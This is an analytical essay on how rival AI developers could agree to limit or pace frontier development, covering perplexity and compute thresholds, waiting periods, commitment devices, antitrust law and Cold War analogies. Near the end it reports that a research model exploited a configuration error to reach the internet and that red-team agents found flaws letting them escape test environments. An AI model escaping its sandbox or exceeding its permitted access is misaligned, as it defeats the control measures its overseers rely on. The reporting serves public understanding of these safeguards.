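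One practical advantage of perplexity over tests of dangerous skills is that a developer can measure it throughout training and stop at the agreed score. Pachocki points out that many teams have worked for years to lower perplexity and that doing so has kept producing more intelligent models. But under a limit, a developer would want a model that became more capable while its perplexity stayed high. The developer might do this by training on less text that resembles the test, or by shifting effort to later stages of training. Perplexity's record as a target to lower is therefore little evidence of how well it would work as a limit.

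Publishing the scores also has a drawback, since competitors learn where OpenAI stands. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, two evenly matched teams take less care once they know they are close. The effect of publication on the race's safety depends on whether companies use the scores to agree on a limit or only to see how far they have to go.

### How far beyond people

On 30 November, eight days after Pachocki's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a broader kind of limit. Their statement for OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*, sets out two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass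 each of a series of capability thresholds.

The first principle goes further than most safety frameworks because it would apply even to a system that behaved exactly as its makers intended. Altman and Brockman argue that something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. They would measure the thresholds by perplexity and other evaluations. Developers would have to meet criteria focused on how well people can monitor the models before passing the first threshold.

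Perplexity can't locate a limit set relative to human ability, though such a limit sounds natural. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that people predicted the next token less accurately than even small models of the GPT-3 generation. By that measure, models passed people years before anyone talked about limiting them. Other tests don't give a single answer either, because the same model can be far better than people at one task and worse at another. Perplexity, which Altman and Brockman call their "closest approximation of model IQ", might rank models against each other, but it doesn't show how far any of them is from human ability.

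Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the statement does not specify where the first limit lies, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The statement also acknowledges that interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". Altman called the proposal a high-level idea and said that the details would matter a lot, NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported. For now, rivals have a principle to negotiate over but could not tell whether anyone was keeping to it.

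### Waiting periods

Amodei's proposal of the same day would limit how soon a model can help build its successor. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, and Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. The company may lengthen its wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei thinks even a short wait stops a new model from going straight to work on the next one.

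In a passage quoted in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, he compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is apt because a fixed wait slows development proportionally more as AI speeds it up. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build each generation of models and cannot start without help from the one before. A 14-day wait makes the cycle 12 per cent longer, and a 90-day wait makes it 75 per cent longer. If AI cut the building time to 30 days, the same waits would make the cycle 47 and 300 per cent longer. However fast the building became, the company could complete at most about 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait or four with a 90-day wait.

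A waiting period has little effect while people do most of the work, and a growing effect as AI takes over more of it. It also doesn't require anyone to guess the level of ability at which the danger begins. But the wait limits only the number of generations, not how much each improves on the last, so four very large steps in a year could still be too many. The company can also keep using its previous model for research during the wait.

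Someone also has to decide when a time limit starts. Anthropic's rule applies to models that advance the frontier, and Amodei's proposed law would apply to models much more capable than their predecessors. A company that improved one model through continual small updates might never produce a "new" model.

The exemption for alignment, security and safety work has a good justification, because keeping the newest model away from safety research would slow the work that pacing is meant to help. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research also gives firms more reason to wait. But safety work and capability work overlap. Safety researchers helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, and the same method made chatbots useful enough to sell. A company under pressure could therefore sincerely classify much of its research as safety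 work.

Tech Trenches compares the 14-day rule to a file of instructions that a coding agent may ignore unless the software enforces it. The comparison is a little unfair, since employees and executives can be held to a published promise in ways that a coding agent cannot. Still, a competitor cannot tell from outside whether a company is waiting or has already started.

### Comparing the candidates

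| Limit | Can rivals see it? | Is it hard to reinterpret? | Is it short of the danger? | Does it keep its meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Partly, from chips and electricity | Yes, once rivals agree what to count | Known before training, but the right number is a guess | No, the same compute buys more ability each year |
| Dangerous capabilities | Only through published or outside tests | No | Often not, because tests need a working model | Mostly |
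| Perplexity | Only with shared test data and comparable units | Partly | Measurable during training, but nobody knows which score is dangerous | Partly, since it misses reasoning and later training |
| Ability relative to people | Not yet | No | Unknown until someone sets a level | Meant to change over time |
| Wait before building a successor | Not from outside | The length is clear, but the trigger and the exemption are not | It slows the approach without setting a stopping place | Partly, since each generation may improve by more |

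No candidate limit meets every criterion, but several have different weaknesses and could be combined to compensate for them. A compute threshold could identify which planned models need close attention before anyone trains them. The results of capability tests could then determine what a developer may do with a model, and a waiting period would give outside testers time to run those tests before the model was used to develop its successor. This combination would be harder to evade than a single number, but it would also be harder to agree on. Rivals would have to negotiate it, whereas "no gas" emerged without negotiation.

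Any of these limits can weaken while every company still claims to respect it. One sign is a model that scores just under a threshold. In *OpenAI Learns to Limbo*, mtslive noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below Anthropic's Mythos on benchmarks while the US government was restricting access to models as strong as Mythos. A single case could be a coincidence, but a series of such results from several companies would be hard to explain that way.

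Changes in wording deserve the same attention, especially shortly before a model would have crossed the line. So do clauses that exempt a company from its commitments. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework under which it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. If every company had such a clause, one company's breach could free all the others to do the same. Companies may also keep separate rules for separate audiences. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another that it treats as the real one.

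The least visible sign is that developers shift work to areas the limit doesn't cover. Under a compute threshold, more of a model's improvement would come from reasoning at run time. Under a perplexity limit, more would come from later stages of training. Under a waiting period, developers would classify a larger share of their work on a new model as safety research for the first 14 days, and a smaller share from day 15.

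## Making a promise to hold back believable

Rivals who have settled on a limit still need a reason to believe the others will keep to it. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, A's promise to hold back changes none of the payoffs. If B believes the promise and holds back, A gets 4 by breaking its word and 3 by keeping it. B can work this out, so it has no reason to believe A.

A promise ought to count for more in the assurance game, because A wants to keep its word as long as B holds back, but it doesn't prove that A is sincere. A does better when B holds back even if A is racing (3 instead of 2), so a company that intended to race would make the same promise as an honest one. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed this out in 1990. Talking may still help two parties who already want to trust each other.

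Companies also tend to promise restraint long before they have anything to give up. By the time they can build a dangerous capability, it is worth far more to them, and the executives who made the promise may have left.

A commitment device is an arrangement that makes breaking a promise costly or impossible, so that others can rely on it. The main kinds are:

- Removing the option. A company that deletes a model's weights can no longer run that model, although it could train another.
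- Posting a penalty. In the prisoner's dilemma the expected penalty must be more than 1, so if outsiders would detect only one breach in four, the penalty itself must be more than 4.
- Handing the decision to someone else, such as a regulator who gains nothing from the race.
- Staking a reputation. This works if customers, recruits and rivals would notice a breach, and if their future trust is worth more than the breach. It works badly when one breach could decide the race.
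- Promising conditionally. A company binds itself only if its rivals do the same, so it never has to hold back alone.

### OpenAI's exit clauses

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made an unusually generous promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building human-level general AI before it did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

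A believable promise of this kind would be valuable because a laggard that had agreed to help would no longer push the leader to cut back on safety, as it does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. But only OpenAI's reputation backs the promise. OpenAI decides whether a rival's values are good enough and how close the rival is to success, and a company can nearly always find fault with a competitor's values. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei wrote in June 2026 that "powerful AI" might arrive within one to two years. If OpenAI had agreed with him and trusted Anthropic, the clause might have applied, but OpenAI released Astra that September.

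OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements after a rival's careless release, but only under certain conditions. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. A reasonable argument for the clause is that one company's safeguards prevent much less harm once a dangerous ability is freely available elsewhere.

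The clause resembles the grim trigger, but the grim trigger works because the response hurts whoever broke the rule first. If OpenAI weakened its safeguards, most of the added danger would fall on the public, so the clause is unlikely to deter a careless rival. Its most useful part is the duty to announce a change, because an outsider could at least catch OpenAI breaking that duty.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

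Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the policy as a set of protocols it was "unilaterally adopting". It highlighted a commitment to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever Anthropic's ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the matching safety procedures. Anthropic expected the pledge to motivate its staff, who would have to solve the safety problems before they could build anything bigger. It also hoped that competitors would adopt similar policies.

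By May 2025, Anthropic's policy even provided for deleting a dangerous model's weights if the company could neither protect them well enough against theft nor find an adequate interim measure. In that case, it would also pause the training of any new model that became equally capable. However, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were good enough, and the company expected to need these stronger restrictions only rarely.

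Anthropic could also rewrite the policy. In the original version, it promised to define each safety level by the time it reached the level below. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment of this kind, saying that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. On 14 May it narrowed ASL-3, its standard for protecting model weights, to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Anthropic said that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the dangers the standard was meant to address. That may well be true, but a rival would have reason to distrust a change made so close to a release.

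Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unilateral pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the danger depends on what all developers do. It says that if one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its safety roadmap contains public goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

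The models in earlier sections only partly support this argument. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race becomes safer when a close second-placed team drops out, because the leader then has a longer lead. Anthropic would answer that the model treats every team as equally willing to cut corners, whereas Anthropic takes more care than the companies that would remain. Its case for continuing therefore depends on it actually being more careful, which it has an obvious interest in believing.

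Critics and defenders also disagree about what Anthropic had promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's defence of the change, argues that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. A critic replied in a comment that the old text had clearly presented itself as unconditional, so the change was massive. Both can be right, because the old policy set out unconditionally when Anthropic would pause, but Anthropic was free to replace the policy. Any rival who relied on the pause was therefore relying on Anthropic to keep the policy.

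### What remains of the pledge

Version 3.0 replaced the pledge with narrower promises that depend on competitors. They cover "highly capable" models, which Anthropic roughly defines as able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic cannot yet match their precautions.

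The promises do not cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless. That case seems the most likely, given how small the leads are, and it is also the one in which fear of being overtaken is greatest. Anthropic itself judges whether either condition applies, and it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

Still, a company can hold back more than it has promised. In version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, and in November it delayed training its next model although rivals were close behind. Such a delay may reduce the danger directly, but competitors cannot plan around it if the company did not promise it beforehand.

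Anthropic has given some control to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and appoints some of its directors. Since April 2026 the trust has also had the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers for the company's risk reports. But under version 3.0 of the policy, the board only has to consult the trust before making changes. The company's promises would be much easier to believe if the trust could veto changes that weaken the policy.

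Reputation seems to have been a weak restraint. Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise in February and still went public in November, in a listing that *Anthropic* (2026), an article in the Greek financial newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, called historic. The company's shares rose 5 per cent on the day it announced the training delay, so investors did not obviously punish restraint either. But one day's trading in a newly listed and volatile share is very weak evidence.

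### Promises that take effect only together

A conditional pledge binds its signatories only once enough others have signed. Suppose A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma and each can sign a pledge to hold back. An outsider will enforce the pledge only if both sign. If either refuses, both race as before.

| Conditional pledge | B signs | B does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| A signs | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| A does not sign | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

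A can gain by signing the pledge and cannot lose. If A alone had promised to hold back and B had raced, A would have received a payoff of 1, and the pledge rules out that outcome. A has to trust the enforcer but not B's intentions.

The pledge may still never take effect. If A is sure that B will refuse, A gains nothing by signing, so mutual refusal is also an equilibrium. Even a small cost can deter A from signing. If lawyers and negotiations cost A 0.1, it should sign only if it thinks B is more than 10 per cent likely to sign. Companies may also sign for the credit because they expect somebody else to refuse. The signatures would then show very little about who was willing to slow down.

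More parties make the problem harder. If ten companies each have an independent 90 per cent chance of signing, the chance that all ten sign is only 35 per cent. If the pledge needs only eight signatures, the chance that it takes effect rises to 93 per cent, but each company would then prefer to be one of the two left outside, and two outsiders at the frontier could undo the work of the other eight.

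Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors has a similar logic, but its rivals have signed nothing and no outsider enforces the promise. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies instead asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), their statement, warns that such research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. It has 1,171 signatures by its website's count, including those of Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

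The signatories asked for the means to make an agreement to slow down possible. *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, from The Decoder, points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. They also did not promise to slow down themselves or name conditions under which they would. Not all of them were eager to use the means they asked for. Danny Sawyer of Google considered deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

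John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. This could matter in an assurance game, where each company would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same, because rivals find it harder to stay suspicious of each other when their senior people have publicly signed the same statement. But the signatories signed as individuals, and their companies' boards may not share their views.

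### Penalties for those who sign and cheat

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds conditional pledges to the SAFE/UNSAFE race from the section on repeated races. Before the race, two developers may pledge to play SAFE throughout, and the pledge takes effect only if both accept. A developer that signs and then plays UNSAFE suffers a penalty that slows its later work. One that refuses to sign can play UNSAFE without penalty. In one version the cheated partner imposes the penalty and loses some speed by doing so, and in another an outside institution imposes it.

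Some developers in the model sign the pledge and cheat, some refuse and race openly, and some refuse but work safely anyway. Others sign, act safely with fellow signatories, punish those that cheat, and race against anyone who has refused to sign. In a short race, two of these punishing signatories earn as much as any two safe developers. If one meets an open racer, both race and each earns what two open racers would. Leaving aside the cost of signing, punishing signatories therefore do better than open racers whenever mutual safety earns more than mutual racing. If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, mutual safety earns more at any risk of a setback above 0.33. Without pledges, developers learned to be safe only above 0.78. The pledge removes this gap because a developer that refuses to sign gains no advantage over a punishing signatory.

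Cheats remain a problem if punishing them slows the punisher too much. In Han and colleagues' main example, the penalty cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. The partner still finishes first if punishing lowers its own speed from 1 to 0.7, but the cheat wins if punishing lowers it to 0. Cheats did appear in the simulations when punishing slowed the partner this much.

Han and colleagues compared this system with one that penalises all unsafe work, whether or not the developer has signed a pledge. When penalties were severe and cost little to impose, the blanket system made developers too cautious at risks below 0.33, where they would all have earned more by working quickly. A regulator could exempt those cases if it knew how large the risk was, but nobody knows that early in a technology's development. With voluntary pledges, developers sign when the danger makes it worthwhile and otherwise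 race openly.

This is a good argument for pledges when a failure mainly harms the developer, but a much weaker one when others bear the harm, because this model, like the earlier one, includes only the developers' earnings. Developers might decline to sign at a level of risk that the public would never accept, and the voluntary system would not restrain them.

### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause reduces what a company can gain by racing, so a smaller penalty is enough to keep it to its word. In the version Bova and colleagues designed, a company that signs the pledge gives away part of its enormous profits only if all its competitors have signed too.

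The earlier example had two teams with enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2. Each regarded money given to good causes as 20 per cent as bad as a disaster. The formulas of Bova and colleagues give these results for different pledges:

| Share of the prize pledged | Leader's safety | Leader's expected payoff | Laggard's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Half | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
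| About 65% | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The leading company benefits from the pledge, even though it gives away much of the prize, because the trailing company stops pressuring it to compromise on safety. Bova and colleagues found that signing is most beneficial when the competition is most dangerous, and that companies rarely want to withdraw after they learn who is ahead.

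The result depends heavily on how much the companies care about the good causes. If they regard donated money as 60 per cent as bad as a disaster, pledging half raises the leader's safety only to 0.56 and leaves it with 0.39, slightly less than if nobody had pledged. If they regard it as no better than a disaster, the clause does not change their behaviour. The clause also shares out only money, so a company or state that fears a rival's military power would have nearly as much reason to race as before.

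### The antitrust obstacle

Companies that try to bind each other risk breaking competition law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among rivals to delay better products could be one. Good motives alone do not make such an agreement lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

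Even a public conditional promise can cause legal trouble. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. The commission alleged that Valassis had used a call with investors to tell its only US rival that it would stop a price war if the rival did the same. An AI company that announced "we will slow down if they do" would make a similar offer about speed. Courts and regulators might well treat safety more favourably than prices, but a company's lawyers could not promise that.

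By November 2026 this had become a practical question for AI companies. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) linked it to the debate that Amodei's September essay had started. A company can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement. American law also generally protects joint lobbying of the government, even by rivals, so a joint request such as *Pacing the Frontier* carries much less antitrust risk than a private pact. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, or it could impose the limit itself, so that companies would not need an agreement.

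### Law

A law can combine a penalty with a decision made by someone outside the race. It also binds companies that would never have signed a pledge, so within one country no company has to hold back alone.

Amodei has moved steadily towards this view. In June 2025 he wanted a federal transparency standard, and argued that companies might become less willing to disclose their safety practices as models grew more powerful, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. A year later, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control. Under his proposal, a government agency could block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft.

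In November 2026 he proposed five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises. They would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before general release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
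- Government agencies or approved third parties would test and audit models. Authorities could block a model's training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk.
- Companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access.
- Companies would have to observe the waiting period of 60 to 90 days described earlier, and regulators could extend it.
- Models above a given level of ability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, and authorities could stop their training or deployment if they did not.

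Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm their carelessness causes, even if they follow the rules. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

thezvi supports the proposal but doubts that risk reports and tests would constrain a company that wanted to get around them. The power to block a model is a partial answer, provided that the agency has the expertise and political backing to use it.

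California's SB 53 already gives companies' promises some legal force. A large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, and the state can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a violation. But a company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Anthropic says it keeps its compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy so that the policy can stay focused on the company's most important measures. The separation also makes the policy, which is the more ambitious document, easier to revise.

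President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

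Its main strength is that the leading American rivals signed the same document in public, so none of them had to go first. It could also prepare the way for legislation. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act built on companies' voluntary safety frameworks.

### Who would the rules protect?

Some critics suspect that the leading companies want regulation to keep newcomers out. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argued that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and "close the club behind them". He also objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

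The worry about newcomers has some basis, since Han and colleagues note that heavy regulation is harder on start-ups than on large firms. Anthropic tried to address this in its June framework, which would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Most start-ups would be exempt. But the rules would start to apply to a company just as it became large enough to challenge the leaders, and a uniform waiting period would make it harder for a fast-improving challenger to catch up.

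Other parts of Amodei's proposal fit the accusation less well. A company that mainly wanted protection would have reason to ask for a federal law overriding stricter state rules, and for immunity from lawsuits once it complied. Amodei opposes both. That doesn't prove his motives are pure, but lawmakers can check how each rule would affect competition without knowing what he intended.

Le Pogam's complaint about officials is harder to answer. Amodei wants the authorities to follow clear procedures before they block a model, and state law and liability would still constrain companies if a federal regulator did too little. If the regulator instead blocked too much, or used its power against companies it disliked, a company could challenge the decision in court, but months without its main product would hurt a small developer far more than a large one.

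## Slowing down before anyone else does

Until a law or a joint pledge binds all the leading developers, anyone who wants them to slow down has to hope that one will start alone. That company accepts a definite loss for a chance that the others will follow. In the assurance game described earlier, A and B get 2 each per round while both race. If A holds back for one round while B races, A gets 1. If B then holds back too, both get 4 in every later round. With ten rounds left after that, A gives up 1 for a chance to gain 20, so the attempt is worthwhile if B is more than 5 per cent likely to respond. If holding back alone is a catastrophe that leaves A with −5 instead of 1, A gives up 7, and B has to be more than 35 per cent likely to respond.

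If two racing parties only copy each other's last move, as people in the AI race experiment tended to, they will keep racing until one of them does something different. A small first step breaks this deadlock while keeping the possible loss low.

A company sometimes gains more than it loses by pausing, even if no rival responds. If its test environment lets AI agents out onto the internet, pausing to repair it protects the company whatever its competitors do.

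### Osgood's plan

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for one side to start reducing tension on its own, which he called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. A government announces a small conciliatory step, explains that it is part of a continuing policy, and invites the other side to respond with a step of its own choosing. It then carries out the step on schedule, without waiting for a promise in return, and in a way the other side can check. It keeps taking small steps for a while even if the other side doesn't respond, and can take larger ones if the other side does. If the other side takes advantage, the government responds just firmly enough to undo the advantage.

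Osgood wanted the government to keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate at every stage, so that a failed step would never leave it defenceless. This part of the plan is hard to transfer to AI. A nuclear power keeps its arsenal when it stops testing, but an AI company that stops training has only its lead to fall back on, and it cannot recover the time it loses during the pause by resuming later.

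### Four attempts from the Cold War

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just finished a large series of tests. The United States and Britain were about to begin theirs, so they did not stop. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a treaty would open. Both sides hurried to test before that date, and the Soviet Union continued for a few days after it. All three countries then stopped testing for nearly three years.

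No treaty or inspections backed the moratorium, and the promises behind it weakened. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice. Khrushchev said the Soviet Union would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. It had prepared in secret, and it carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest man-made explosion in history. The United States resumed within two weeks, but at first only with smaller, underground tests.

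Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts that a rival who can prepare in secret will gain a head start, as the Soviets did. Kennedy concluded in March 1962 that the United States should never again accept a moratorium without inspection. He also thought a free country could not keep its best scientists working on experiments that might never take place.

Kennedy nevertheless announced on 10 June 1963 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and that talks on a test ban would open in Moscow. The Soviet press printed the speech in full. Eight weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni traced the small, matching concessions that the American and Soviet governments made in 1963,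 and treated them as a test of ideas like Osgood's.

This was a favourable case for restraint. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous October, and they had been discussing a ban for years. The promise also required little sacrifice, because each had completed a large series of atmospheric tests in late 1962. Both countries kept testing underground and carried out most of their nuclear tests after the treaty.

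The fastest response came in 1991. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world, remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. The two governments removed thousands of weapons from service without waiting for a treaty. But each had its own reasons. The Soviet Union was falling apart after a failed coup, which made scattered warheads a danger to everyone. The end of the Warsaw Pact had also removed most of the purpose of short-range weapons in Europe. There were no inspections, and American officials later doubted that Russia had done everything it promised.

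Rivals do not always reciprocate a first step. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. He extended the halt until early 1987, but the Reagan administration kept testing throughout. When first steps succeeded, in 1963 and 1991, the rival already had reason to give up what it was asked to give up. Those cases are fairly good evidence that an announcement can speed up a bargain both sides want, but they offer little evidence that it can create one.

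### What AI companies held back in 2026

The table lists the main pauses and delays that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed.

| Date | What the company held back | How long | Stated reason | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: general release of a Mythos-class model | About four months | Safeguards against cyber misuse were not ready | Meta released a weaker model in April; OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cyber tools in September |
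| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Monitoring, alignment and security had to improve | Rival chiefs endorsed pacing in September |
| August | OpenAI: its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | More evidence of alignment needed | As above |
| September | OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 during the pause |
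| From October | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still withheld on 18 November | More time needed to meet safety standards | Google released four Gemini 4 models |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Security of the weights, and alignment | OpenAI called for shared limits |
| November | Anthropic: general release of some frontier models | No end date | Detection of misuse had to improve | OpenAI called for shared limits |

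Anthropic had trained a Mythos-class model by February and announced it in April, but the public could not use one until June, according to an October post on X by Amodei, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). When Anthropic announced the model, it gave selected partners access so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, called it the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that its developer had initially withheld from the public altogether.

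In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirmed the company's two-week pause and the hold on its largest run. *Path to Astra* later said that this run had restarted on 28 August. Right after the July break-in, OpenAI had also stopped running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. The paused work on Astra could resume only as engineers moved it to more secure systems, starting with safety research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued in the meantime. Brockman later said that OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

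The September pause was broader but shorter. After a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It then had teams of AI agents attack its defences. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that the agents had found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their test environments and reach the internet. It repaired these flaws before restarting.

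Press reports in late September said OpenAI had shelved an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed on 18 November that the company was holding the model back, but gave no release date.

Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in his essay of 30 November and in a post on X. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had by then moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

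Few of these measures follow Osgood's plan closely. OpenAI announced the August pause only after it had happened. It did not answer questions about when the slowdown had begun or when work would return to normal pace, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, a Russian report based on The Guardian. On 23 October, it announced that training had restarted on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival cannot respond to a pause that it learns about afterwards, and it may keep holding back or worrying after the pause has ended.

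### What six weeks cost

A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the six to twelve months by which Amodei says American companies lead Chinese developers. Two such delays in a row could therefore lose Anthropic first place at home while leaving at least half of the lead over China. OpenAI's 11 days would use up about an eighth of a three-month lead. A company that is already behind would fall further back if it paused.

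These fractions assume that the company makes no progress during the delay while its rivals keep working. But Anthropic's smaller research projects continue. According to the Russian magazine Profile, Amodei wrote in a footnote that these projects would recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it. If they recovered two weeks, the company would lose a third of a three-month lead instead of half.

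Withholding a release has different consequences. Anthropic held Mythos back for four months, which is longer than a three-month lead, but it had already built the model and could learn from it during that time. It lost sales, and rivals had time to catch up with what it could offer customers. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

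A company that lacks the computers to serve more customers loses little by keeping a model off the market. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September, while Altman was considering a slowdown, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because of demand for Astra.

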